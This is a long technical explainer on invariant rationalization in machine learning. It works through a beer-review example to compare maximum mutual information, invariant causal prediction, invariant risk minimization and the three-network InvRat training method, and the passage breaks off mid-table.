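# Invariant rationalization: explanations that stay valid across environments

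## What is a rationale, and what makes one good?

Selective rationalization trains a machine-learning model to give an explanation with each prediction. The model picks out a small part of its input, called the rationale, and predicts from that part alone. A rationale might be a few words of a review or a few atoms and bonds of a molecule. Invariant rationalization, which Chang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), also requires the rationale to have the same relation to the predicted label in every part of the training data, for instance in the reviews of every brand. This requirement addresses a weakness of ordinary selective rationalization, which looks for the words that predict best and may pick words that only happen to accompany the right answer.

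### How the selection works

Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer. The reviewer gave its smell a good score. In the sentence on smell, the reviewer mentions "barnyaardy funk", earthy aromas, grass and lemon peel. In the sentence on palate, the reviewer calls the taste similar to the aroma and adds citrus notes and oak. In a closing sentence, the reviewer sums up the beer as "very funky and earthy", crisp and easy to drink. The model must predict from the review whether the smell score was positive or negative.

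Two neural networks divide the work. The selector reads the entire review and puts out a mask m, a row of ones and zeros with one entry for each word. Multiplying the two gives the rationale, Z = m ⊙ X, where X is the input and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A word with a one passes through, and a word with a zero goes blank. The predictor receives Z and nothing else, and from it predicts the label Y. Whatever the selector leaves out is the complement. If the selector keeps only the sentence on smell, the predictor has to work from funk, grass and lemon peel, with no access to the remark that the beer was crisp. (Papers also call the selector a generator or an extractor.)

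Nobody tells the selector which words to keep, since the training data hold only reviews and scores. It needs a criterion, and the usual one is maximum mutual information (MMI):

max I(Y; Z), where Z = m ⊙ X and m is one of the permitted masks.

The mutual information I(Y; Z) equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label before reading the rationale minus the uncertainty after reading it. H(Y) is fixed by the data, so the best rationale is the one that minimizes H(Y|Z). In practice, training uses the predictor's cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the true label a low probability, in place of H(Y|Z), and adjusts both the selector and predictor networks to reduce it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes this as a cooperative game in which both networks share the objective of accurate prediction.

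On its own, this criterion would accept the whole review, because no part of a text can carry more information than the whole. Two constraints therefore limit the selection. One keeps the share of selected words near a preset level, and the other penalizes every switch between selected and unselected words. Selecting three adjacent words in the middle of a review produces two switches, while selecting three scattered words produces six. Chang and colleagues also use a stricter version, in which the selector chooses only where a single unbroken block of fixed length starts. Both versions are meant to produce rationales that a person can read, but neither tests whether people can read them.

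*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that MMI is still the most widely used criterion, but identifies a defect in it. Suppose a restaurant review calls the food delicious and then adds that the writer likes it very much. Either phrase reveals the verdict, so once the selector has one, adding the other hardly lowers the remaining uncertainty, and training gives the selector little incentive to include both. The resulting rationale can omit evidence. The gueuze review illustrates a worse possible failure, in which the selector chooses the wrong evidence altogether.

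### Where the scheme comes from

In *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) trace the term "rationale" to 2007 work by Omar Zaidan and others, who had people mark the passages that supported a label and used the markings as extra training data. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to find the passages without such markings, requiring only that the selection be short and sufficient for the prediction.

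Lei and colleagues tested their model on 1.5 million beer reviews from BeerAdvocate. For about a thousand of these, annotators had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence discussed, so the researchers could measure what percentage of the selected words fell in the right sentences. For appearance, the model scored 96.3% while keeping 14% of the text. A network that ranked words by attention, the weights a neural network uses to combine its input words, scored 80.6%, and a simple linear classifier scored 38.3%. The new model scored 95.1% on smell and 80.2% on palate, the hardest of the three aspects.

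These numbers are impressive for a model that never saw a marked passage, but Lei and colleagues had made the task much easier beforehand. People who like how a beer smells tend to like how it tastes, and the scores for pairs of aspects had an average correlation of 63.5% and a maximum of 79.1%. Lei and colleagues warned that this could confuse the model, so for each aspect they trained it on a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the scores were less correlated. Four years later, Chang and colleagues did the opposite and trained on the reviews with the strongest correlations to see which methods would fail.

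Much of the work in between concerned training. Keeping or dropping a word is a discrete choice, so gradients can't be computed through it directly. Lei and colleagues estimated them by sampling many masks, which was noisy. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) replaced this estimate with a kind of random variable that ordinary gradient methods can handle. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, gave up joint training. In their method, one model scores the words, an extractor keeps the highest-scoring ones, and a separate predictor learns from the extracts alone. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* added a third network that tries to guess the label from the unselected words, and rewarded the selector when that network did poorly. This was partly to prevent degenerate rationales, in which the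 selection has no relevant content and merely signals the label to the predictor.

The design is still in use. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) applies a form of it to collections of text approaching a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier works from a handful of selected passages that a reader can inspect.

### Why not explain a finished model?

The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which means training a model without restriction and explaining it afterwards. Usually a second, simpler procedure approximates the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that always matched the model could replace it. If the procedure agrees with the model on 90% of cases, its explanations are still false for the other 10%, and the user can't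 tell which cases those are.

Rudin's other, more fundamental objection is that an explanatory model can misdescribe how the original model reaches its predictions, even when the two models' predictions agree. For example, most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, an explanatory model that relied on race could reproduce nearly all of the original's predictions.

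Jain and colleagues explain why a heatmap of attention weights can mislead, even though the weights come from inside the model and once seemed to solve this problem. By the time a modern network assigns the weights, its internal representation of each word includes information from the words around it. A high weight on "lemon" in the gueuze review may therefore be partly due to "crisp" three lines below.

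If the selector blanks out every word outside the rationale, the predictor cannot have used those words. Liu, Deng and colleagues call this guarantee certification of exclusion. It requires building the model this way from the start. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges that for a model that already exists, explanation after the fact may be the only option. The guarantee also covers only the excluded words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

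### Three standards for a good rationale

What would the test be? The literature uses at least three standards, often without saying which.

**Plausibility** is how closely a rationale matches what people, or a known ground truth, mark as the right evidence. The sentence-level check on the beer reviews measures this. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation shows what the model used to reach its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness exclude human judgment, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. **Causal correctness** is whether the rationale contains what really determines the label, which depends on the beer and the reviewers whether or not a model exists. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* when they ask whether a rationale that is faithful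 to a model's prediction is also faithful to the dataset.

In the gueuze review, a rationale can have some of the three properties without the others. Suppose the selector picks the palate sentence and the predictor correctly predicts a good smell score from it. The rationale is faithful because the predictor used that sentence, but it is causally wrong because the score was for smell, and a careful reader would reject it. Now suppose an unrestricted model relies on the palate sentence while a post-hoc method highlights the smell sentence. Readers will approve, and the highlighted words do bear on the score, but the explanation is wrong about what the model used. Finally, suppose a model relies on the closing summary, "Very funky and earthy". This sounds like a description of a smell, and many readers would accept it as the reason for the score. The rationale would be faithful and fairly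 plausible, but the summary gives the writer's general verdict on the beer, not a judgment of its smell.

Experiments have also measured such splits. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) compared ordinary attention weights with weights trained to follow human markings. Human judges preferred the trained weights 34.7% of the time and the ordinary ones 18.0%, and the rest were draws. But the trained weights did worse than chance at identifying the word that had most influenced the model. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the reasoning language models write out before an answer can read as a valid derivation and still omit factors that shaped the result.

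*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which rationales score well on faithfulness but fail to convince an expert. The researchers used two post-hoc methods to extract the passages behind a model's predictions that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. One method, MaRC, scored far above random selection on both of their main faithfulness measures, but a legal expert who read its rationales for ten cases judged that in seven they neither supported the finding nor sufficed for it. The expert judged the same in nine of ten cases for the other method, ISR, though ISR had barely beaten random selection on one of the two measures. Ten cases and one expert are a small sample, and the problem was partly legibility, since many rationales were fragments such as "stated that, based".

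Even the faithfulness of a selector and predictor is disputed. By the usual convention, a rationale is faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, find this too weak because the selector is also a neural network and processes the full text. They imagine a review that finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" at its length. The selector could choose the label from the word "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The rationale would then accurately show the predictor's input but not how the model made its decision.

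### What MMI cannot tell apart

Chang and colleagues accept that a rationale chosen by MMI may faithfully reflect the model's behavior, but they object that it may still fail to explain the relation between the review and the score. In their small worked example, each of the three sentences alone predicts the smell score correctly nine times in ten, and positive and negative scores are equally common. The score then carries one bit of uncertainty, and each sentence removes about 0.53 bits of it, so MMI does not favor the sentence about smell over the other two.

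In their model, the smell sentence influences the score, the score influences the closing summary, and the palate sentence has no direct link to the score. The link from smell sentence to score is a simplification, since the taster's impression presumably produced both, but the smell sentence does describe what the score measures. The closing summary and the palate sentence are spurious features, which predict the label in the training data without determining it, so their relation to the label can change in other data. For example, the correlation between palate and smell would break down in reviews of a brewery whose beers smell wonderful but taste thin. For a model trained without reviews of such beers, these would be out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data from a different distribution than the training data.

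Differences of this kind may already exist within the training set. An environment is a subset of the data whose input distribution differs from that of the other subsets. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues suggest treating each brand as an environment, because some brands are better on appearance and others on palate. Under their invariance condition, a rationale is acceptable only if knowing the environment does not help predict the label once the rationale is known.

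The invariance condition involves only the label, the rationale and the environment, not a human reader or how the model computes its answer, so it appears to aim at causal correctness. But Chang and colleagues also report that their rationales align better with human judgment, and much of the method's appeal comes from the promise of faithfulness. This leaves open which of the three standards invariance serves.

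## How can different environments reveal a spurious feature?

MMI could not distinguish between the three sentences of the gueuze review because all three predicted the smell score equally well. Chang and colleagues distinguish between them by comparing two environments. In their example, the smell sentence has the same relation to the score in both environments, but the other two sentences do not.

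### Three sentences in two environments

Let X1 stand for the smell sentence, X2 for the closing summary and X3 for the palate sentence. Each is 1 if the sentence is favorable and 0 if it is not, and Y is 1 if the smell score is positive. In the first environment, the probabilities are as follows:

- X1 is 1 in half of the reviews.
- Y agrees with X1 with probability 0.9.
- X2 agrees with Y with probability 0.9.
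- X3 copies X1 and X2 when they agree, and is a fair coin flip when they disagree.

X1 is a cause of Y, X2 is an effect of Y, and X3 has no direct link to Y. Each agrees with Y nine times in ten, though this is least obvious for X3. When Y is 1, X1 and X2 are both 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they disagree with probability 0.18. X3 is 1 whenever both are 1 and in half of the cases where they disagree, so it is 1 with probability 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

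The second environment might be a brand whose beers smell better. Favorable smell sentences become slightly more common, so P(X1 = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and nothing else changes. By assumption, Y still agrees with X1 nine times in ten. The share of positive scores rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and Bayes' rule gives for the closing summary:

P(Y=1 | X2=1) = (0.9 × 0.58) / (0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42) = 0.522 / 0.564 ≈ 0.926

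P(Y=0 | X2=0) = (0.9 × 0.42) / (0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.58) = 0.378 / 0.436 ≈ 0.867

Both figures were 0.9 in the first environment. Reviewers still write summaries that agree with the score nine times in ten, but a model that predicts the score from the summary is inferring a cause from its effect, so the probabilities also depend on how common positive scores are. Because positive scores are now more common, a favorable summary is more likely to go with a positive score, and an unfavorable summary is less likely to go with a negative one. The smell sentence avoids this problem because predicting the score from it goes from cause to effect.

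The palate sentence shifts a little less. In the second environment, X3 is 1 with probability 0.916 when Y is 1 and with probability 0.121 when Y is 0. Bayes' rule then gives P(Y=1 | X3=1) ≈ 0.912 and P(Y=0 | X3=0) ≈ 0.883.

This difference is what the invariance condition tests. Chang and colleagues write it as

Y ⟂ E | Z

where E is the environment that a review comes from and ⟂ means statistical independence. An equivalent form is H(Y|Z, E) = H(Y|Z), meaning that the remaining uncertainty about the label is the same with and without the environment. The full criterion keeps the MMI objective and the limits on length, and adds the condition as a constraint:

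max I(Y; Z), where Z = m ⊙ X and Y ⟂ E | Z.

Only the smell sentence, of the three, satisfies the invariance condition on its own. An empty rationale also fails, because the overall share of positive scores differs between the environments (0.50 and 0.58).

Chang and colleagues write that this small change in X1 "suffices to expose" the other two sentences. That is true if the probabilities are known exactly, but in real reviews the difference between 0.900 and 0.926 is easy to miss. A standard significance test at the 5% level would need about 1,900 reviews with favorable summaries from each brand to detect it 80% of the time. Reading the summary removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty, and then learning the brand removes less than 0.002 bits more. Training turns the condition into a penalty on this second reduction, so the penalty is small unless brands differ more than they do here.

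### Two sentences can pass together

Chang and colleagues check the sentences one at a time, but a rationale may contain several. The next calculation is not theirs, though it uses only their probabilities. Suppose the selector picks both the smell sentence and the closing summary. If both are favorable,

P(Y=1 | X1=1, X2=1) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988.

If the two disagree, the probability of a positive score is 0.5, and if both are unfavorable, it is 0.012. These probabilities are all conditional on X1, so they do not depend on how often smell sentences are favorable. They are therefore the same in both environments, and the pair satisfies the invariance condition exactly, just as X1 alone does.

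The pair also carries more information. It leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the score, where X1 alone leaves 0.47. The share of correct guesses stays at 90%, because the sentences disagree in 18% of reviews and the model can then only toss a coin, but the pair shows which guesses are safe. A selector that maximizes I(Y; Z) under the invariance condition would thus prefer the pair to the smell sentence. The same calculation for every possible rationale gives this table:

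| Rationale | P(Y=1) if all selected sentences are favorable: environment 1 | Environment 2 | Information about Y in environment 1 (bits) | Satisfies Y ⟂ E given Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0 | no |
| X1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.53 | yes |
| X2 | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.53 | no |
| X3 | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.53 | no |
| X1, X2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.74 | yes |
| X1, X3 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.61 | yes |
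| X2, X3 | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.61 | no |
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.74 | yes |

Every rationale that contains X1 passes. Limiting rationales to one sentence would restore the intended answer, since X1 is the only single sentence that passes. But the length limit is meant to keep rationales readable and has no connection to the number of causes. If the limit were two sentences, the selector would add the summary.

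The other remedy is an environment that also changes how the summary depends on the score. Suppose that the second brand's beers smell good but taste thin, so that summaries agree with the smell score only 70% of the time. The figure for the pair then falls from 0.988 to 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.955, and the pair fails the condition. The smell and palate sentences together also fail (0.922 instead of 0.940), because X3 partly copies X2, which leaves only X1. Chang and colleagues' definition of an environment allows such shifts, and they remark that changes in X2 and X3 would add to the differences between environments. Excluding the pair requires these changes, which are helpful but not necessary for excluding single sentences.

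Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define the stable blanket as the set of variables that gives the best prediction among all sets whose relation to the target is stable. It contains the target's direct causes, any direct effects that the environments don't disturb, and the other causes of those effects. If the environments disturb every variable except the target, the stable blanket contains only the direct causes. The two environments in the example disturb only X1, so the stable blanket is X1 and X2, which matches the table.

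*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) separates two requirements that other work often combines under the phrase "sufficiently diverse" environments. Descendant activation requires any set of features that contains a direct or indirect effect of the target to have a different relation to the target in at least two environments. Parent activation requires the same of any set that lacks at least one of the target's direct causes. If both hold and no environment interferes with the target itself, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects. The example satisfies parent activation but not descendant activation.

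Even with both, the invariant set is not unique. The gueuze review also mentions a bottling date, and adding a detail like that to the rationale would not change the predictions. Patel proves only that the direct causes form the smallest invariant set, so a criterion meant to find causes should prefer small sets to informative ones.

Including the extra sentence is the better choice if the rationale is meant to predict the scores of brands that differ only in how good they smell. But the pair is causally incorrect, because the summary did not produce the score.

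### Invariant causal prediction

The condition comes from work on finding causes. In a causal model, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes is known to stay the same when someone intervenes on any variables other than the target. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) therefore looks for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same. The set of direct causes must be one of them.

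Invariant causal prediction tests every possible set of variables and discards those whose relation to the target differs significantly between environments. It reports only the variables that all the surviving sets have in common. If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, the reported variables are all true causes with a probability of at least 95%, because whenever the true set survives, any variable common to all the surviving sets must belong to it.

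This rule gives the intended answer for the reviews, because four rationales in the table are invariant and X1 is the only sentence in all four. Invariant causal prediction and invariant rationalization use the same condition, but when several sets meet it, Peters and colleagues keep what those sets have in common, while Chang and colleagues take the most informative set.

The cautious rule may name no causes. This happens with a single environment, because the empty set passes the test. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that environments with little relevant variation have a similar effect, because many sets pass and have few members in common. An empty list is an acceptable result for a scientist looking for causes, but a selector has to give the predictor some words.

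One of Peters and colleagues' examples uses gene activity data that includes measurements from cells in which experimenters had knocked out a gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C was clearly more variable in the knockout data than in the ordinary data. Among measurements with the same activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause, and the method would return it if every other set of genes that passed the test also contained it.

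Experiments of this kind are rare outside the laboratory, so Peters and colleagues also consider splitting ordinary data into artificial environments. The splitting variable must not be an effect of the target, so one that precedes the target in time will do. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) add in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* that it must not be a direct cause of the target either. They also write the invariance condition as Y ⟂ E | X_S, where X_S is a set of variables, the form Chang and colleagues use. In their application, the target is a country's fertility rate, the environments are continents, and the candidate causes are nine indicators such as infant mortality, education spending and income per head. The analysis pointed to child mortality as a key cause, but they call their choice of variables debatable.

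The brand of a beer meets half of this rule because the brand exists before the review. It may not meet the other half, because reviewers might give a famous brand a higher smell score than their own words justify. The brand would then affect the score directly, and even the smell sentence would fail the condition. Splitting the reviews by the score, or by anything calculated from it, would break the rule.

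Invariant causal prediction cannot be used directly to select words. A review of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to test. The tests are also unreliable when the shape of the relation is unknown. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs wrongly rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The method also assumes that each variable means the same thing in every example, but the seventeenth word of one review is unrelated to the seventeenth word of another.

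### Invariant risk minimization

The last problem is even harder with images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so the network can succeed by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Ordinary testing would not reveal this out-of-distribution error, because test photographs from the same collection would show the same landscapes.

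The remedy is to record where each photograph comes from. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows is strong but variable, whereas the shape of a cow is the same in both. Researchers usually lose this information by shuffling all their data before dividing them into training and test sets.

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation, meaning any function of the input that a network can calculate, such that the same classifier on top of it is the best possible one in every environment. They illustrate this with three numerical variables. X1 causes Y, which equals X1 plus noise, and X2 equals Y plus noise of its own. The variance of X1 and the variance of the noise in Y are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X1 gives a weight of 1 in both environments, while regressing it on X2 gives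 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. Regressing it on both variables gives X2 a weight of 0.909 in the first and 0.952 in the second.

The pair fails here, although the corresponding pair of sentences passed, because the best weight for an effect depends on how noisy the target is. These environments change that noise, while Chang and colleagues' environments change only how often X1 is favorable. Strictly speaking, X1 also violates Y ⟂ E | X1 in this example, because Y varies more around its predicted value in the noisier environment. Arjovsky and colleagues' definition allows this, since for the usual loss functions it requires only that the average of Y, given the representation, be the same in every environment. For a label with two values, the two conditions are equivalent, because the average determines the whole distribution.

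Arjovsky and colleagues colored images of handwritten digits red or green and set the task of predicting whether each digit is below five. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that uses only the shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The color agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) ran this task in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* and measured accuracy in the worst environment. Ordinary training reached 17%, invariant risk minimization 59%, and their own variant 62%. Color is an effect of the label here, and the environments change how it depends on the label, which is the kind of shift missing from the example with three sentences.

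The trainable version of invariant risk minimization is an approximation, and later studies that Patel cites found that it can miss the invariance it is meant to capture. Chang and colleagues apply the central idea of invariant risk minimization to rationales, but they restrict the representation to a selection of the original words, because a person cannot read an arbitrary mixture of the input. The selection can differ from review to review.

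### The worst-case guarantee

The cow on the beach suggests a further claim for invariance: a model that relies on the cause should hold up better on new data. Chang and colleagues prove a version of this for their three variables. The predictor learns the relation between the rationale and the label from the training environment. An imaginary adversary then designs the test environment so as to make the predictor's cross-entropy loss as large as possible. The adversary may change

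- how often X1 takes each value,
- how X2 depends on X1 and Y, and
- how X3 depends on X1 and X2.

The adversary may not change how Y depends on X1. Under these rules, no rationale has a smaller worst-case loss than X1.

The probabilities from the first environment give the size of the effect, though this calculation is again not in the paper. A predictor that reads only the smell sentence has a loss of 0.47 bits per review, which the adversary cannot change. A predictor that reads only the closing summary starts with the same loss, but the adversary can make every summary contradict the score, which makes every guess wrong and raises the loss to 3.32 bits. A predictor that reads both sentences has a loss of 0.26 bits as long as the summary keeps its usual relation to the score, and 1.54 bits in the worst case. That worst case is worse than having no rationale, since assigning a probability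 of 0.5 to every label gives a loss of 1 bit.

The proof uses a milder attack. Fix any frequency for X1 and let the adversary turn X2 and X3 into pure noise. Write Z for an arbitrary rationale and Z₁ for the part of it that belongs to X1, which may be empty. Then

loss of Z ≥ H(Y | Z₁) ≥ H(Y | X1) = loss of X1.

The first inequality holds because only Z₁ still carries information about the label, and no predictor can have a loss below the remaining uncertainty. The second holds because part of X1 cannot carry more information about the label than all of X1. The equality holds because the relation between X1 and Y is the same in training and test. Since changes to X2 and X3 cannot affect the loss of X1, its worst-case loss is no higher than that of Z at any frequency, including the one that suits the adversary best.

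The theorem assumes sufficient training data, a predictor that is flexible enough to learn any relation and is not told the environment, and training that finds the best solution. Koyama and Yamaguchi add that the result covers only one specific causal diagram. A larger gap is that the theorem concerns X1 and its proof takes X1 as known, so it does not establish that the invariance condition finds X1. In the three-sentence example, maximizing information under this condition leads to the pair, which the guarantee does not cover.

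The outcome also depends on how much the adversary may change. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) had already proved a similar theorem, which shows that predicting from any set of variables with an invariant relation to the target minimizes the worst-case error over all test distributions that preserve this relation. By that reasoning, the pair of sentences is also optimal if the summary keeps its relation to the score. X1 is optimal in Chang and colleagues' theorem because their adversary can break that relation.

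Real brands may never be that extreme. Koyama and Yamaguchi use the example of a dog photographed on grass to explain when the invariant predictor is the best choice. For every such photo, it must be possible to take a studio photo of the same dog in the same light, against an empty background that gives no clue. If the model will only see animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps, and ignoring it reduces accuracy. Likewise, if summaries agree with smell scores nine times in ten for every brand, leaving out the summary raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.47 bits with no benefit on any brand.

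Invariance can help even without an adversary. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compared average errors in a linear model where the strength of a spurious relation varies at random from task to task. If that strength averages zero, the invariant predictor has a smaller average error on new tasks than a predictor trained on all variables with the data pooled. If the average isn't zero, the invariant predictor still has the smaller average error once the strength varies enough.

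All of these results assume that the relation between cause and label will also hold in the test data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that nobody can check this on the training data, and they believe that no useful guarantee for unseen data is possible without some such assumption. The assumption is strong for the beer reviews, because the taster's unrecorded impression produces both the smell sentence and the score. If brands leave different impressions and the sentence captures the impression only roughly, the brand will still help predict the score after one has read the sentence. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) analyzes models with hidden causes of this kind. An invariant relation is not guaranteed in these models even if the environments do not intervene on the target itself, and in some models no set of observed variables has an invariant relation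 to the target.

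## How is a model trained to select invariant rationales?

Invariant causal prediction tests every set of variables against the invariance condition, but a review has far too many possible rationales to test each one. Chang and colleagues instead turn the condition into a penalty that gradient training can reduce. Their method, InvRat, gives the same rationale to two predictors, only one of which also receives the environment the review comes from. If that predictor performs better, the rationale violates the condition, and the penalty grows with the difference in performance.

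### Turning the condition into two losses

InvRat starts from the entropy form of the invariance condition,

H(Y|Z, E) = H(Y|Z).

Knowing the environment cannot, on average, make the label more uncertain, so the left side is never larger than the right. The difference between the two sides measures how badly a rationale violates the condition.

Like ordinary MMI training, this method uses prediction losses in place of the entropies. A predictor's cross-entropy loss on one review is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the true label. With enough data and training, a flexible predictor's average loss falls to H(Y|Z) if its input is only the rationale, and to H(Y|Z, E) if its input also includes the environment.

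InvRat therefore trains three networks:

- The selector g turns the review X into a rationale, Z = g(X).
- The environment-agnostic predictor f_i predicts the label from Z.
- The environment-aware predictor f_e predicts the label from Z and E.

Write ℓ for the cross-entropy loss on one review and E[·] for the average over reviews. The two predictors have the losses

L_i = E[ℓ(Y; f_i(Z))] and L_e = E[ℓ(Y; f_e(Z, E))],

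and training adjusts each predictor to minimize its own loss. The selector minimizes

L_i + λ h(L_i − L_e).

The term L_i is the old MMI objective, and L_i − L_e is the gap between the predictors. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and h is a convex function that increases with the gap. Chang and colleagues suggest h(t) = t or h(t) = ReLU(t), which equals t for positive t and 0 otherwise.

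The choice of h matters when the aware predictor is temporarily worse than the invariant one, which makes the gap negative. With h(t) = t, the selector's objective is (1 + λ)L_i − λL_e, so the selector can still lower it by making the aware predictor worse. ReLU removes this incentive. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) chose it for that reason when they applied InvRat to tweets in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*.

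The aware predictor also needs a way to use the environment. Chuang and colleagues learn one vector per environment, the same length as a word vector, and add it to the word vectors that f_e receives. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), a method for data without predefined environments, uses the same kind of penalty but fits a separate predictor for each environment. Separate predictors necessarily use the environment, but each has less data to learn from.

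### Why this solves the constrained problem

Chang and colleagues also write the training as a single game:

min over g and f_i, max over f_e, of L_i + λ h(L_i − L_e).

The aware predictor can raise this expression only by lowering L_e, that is, by predicting the label better. The selector therefore cooperates with the agnostic predictor and competes with the aware one.

If both predictors are flexible enough and fully trained, then L_i = H(Y|Z) and L_e = H(Y|Z, E). Minimizing L_i therefore maximizes the rationale's information about Y, as under MMI. The gap L_i − L_e can't be negative, so requiring it to be at most zero is equivalent to the invariance condition. The selector's objective is then the Lagrangian of this constrained problem, which is the original objective plus a weighted penalty for violating the constraint.

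This argument shows that λ must be positive when the constraint matters, but it does not determine its value. It also assumes that both losses have reached their limits, which never quite happens in training.

### Length limits and the missing gradient

The limits on length come in a soft and a hard version. In the soft version, the selector decides on each word separately, and the limits on word share and switches become two extra terms in its objective:

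μ₁ |(1/N) E[Σ mₙ] − α| + μ₂ E[Σ |mₙ − mₙ₋₁|].

Here N is the number of words, mₙ is 1 if the selector keeps word n, α is the target share of words, and μ₁ and μ₂ are weights. Chuang and colleagues set α = 0.2, μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 5 and λ = 10. Chang and colleagues warn that the soft version needs careful tuning because all three weights interact.

In the hard version, the selector scores every position, and the rationale is the block of l words that starts at the highest-scoring position. Chang and colleagues used this version for the beer reviews, where the competing methods did much worse with soft limits.

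Picking the highest score is again a discrete choice, so it has no usable gradient. Chang and colleagues therefore use the straight-through technique, which computes the prediction with the real mask of ones and zeros but computes the gradient as if the mask were smooth. To get the smooth mask, they convert the scores into a probability distribution over the block's starting positions, then set each word's value to the probability that the block covers it.

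For example, suppose a text has five words and the block covers two. If the start probabilities for positions one to four are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the real mask keeps words two and three, while the smooth mask is 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If including word four would lower the loss, the gradient raises the scores of positions three and four, the two starting points that would cover it. The selector can therefore learn about words it did not select. However, the gradient is only a rough guide because it comes from a different function than the one that made the prediction.

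### The training loop

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of reviews with their labels and environments.
2. Run the selector on each review, and blank out the words it drops.
3. Hold the selector fixed. Adjust f_i to lower L_i and f_e to lower L_e, for one or more steps each.
4. Hold both predictors fixed. Compute the gap on the current rationales, and adjust the selector to lower L_i + λ h(L_i − L_e) plus any length terms, with the straight-through gradient where the mask requires it.
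5. Repeat with a new batch. From time to time, measure performance on separate validation data, and keep the version that does best.

The aware predictor is used only during training. After that, a new review goes through just the selector and the agnostic predictor, so the model does not need the review's environment as an input.

Chang and colleagues used recurrent networks (which read a text word by word) and batches of 500 reviews. In the published version of their paper, they add that they used the validation data to tune λ, h, and the number of consecutive steps for each network. They also started training from several random initializations, because single runs could get stuck in poor solutions.

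The extra networks require more computation. Chuang and colleagues built all three networks from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and one run took about nine hours, compared with two for an ordinary classifier. They also had to use the smaller version of RoBERTa to run three copies at once.

### How large must λ be?

The following calculation for the three-sentence example uses Chang and colleagues' probabilities but does not appear in their paper. The two environments are mixed equally, h(t) = t, and each rationale can contain one sentence.

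For the smell sentence, the loss is the same with or without the environment:

H(Y|X1) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.4690.

In the mixed data, 53.2% of the summaries are favorable. A favorable summary goes with a positive score with probability 0.914, and an unfavorable one with a negative score with probability 0.885. The remaining uncertainty is 0.4246 bits in the favorable case and 0.5159 bits in the unfavorable one, so

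H(Y|X2) ≈ 0.532 × 0.4246 + 0.468 × 0.5159 ≈ 0.4673.

If the predictor also receives the environment as input, the uncertainty is 0.4690 bits in the first environment and 0.4623 in the second, or 0.4656 on average. The palate sentence works the same way.

| Rationale | Loss without environment (bits) | Loss with environment (bits) | Gap (bits) | λ above which the smell sentence wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
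| X1 (smell) | 0.4690 | 0.4690 | 0 | – |
| X2 (summary) | 0.4673 | 0.4656 | 0.0017 | 0.99 |
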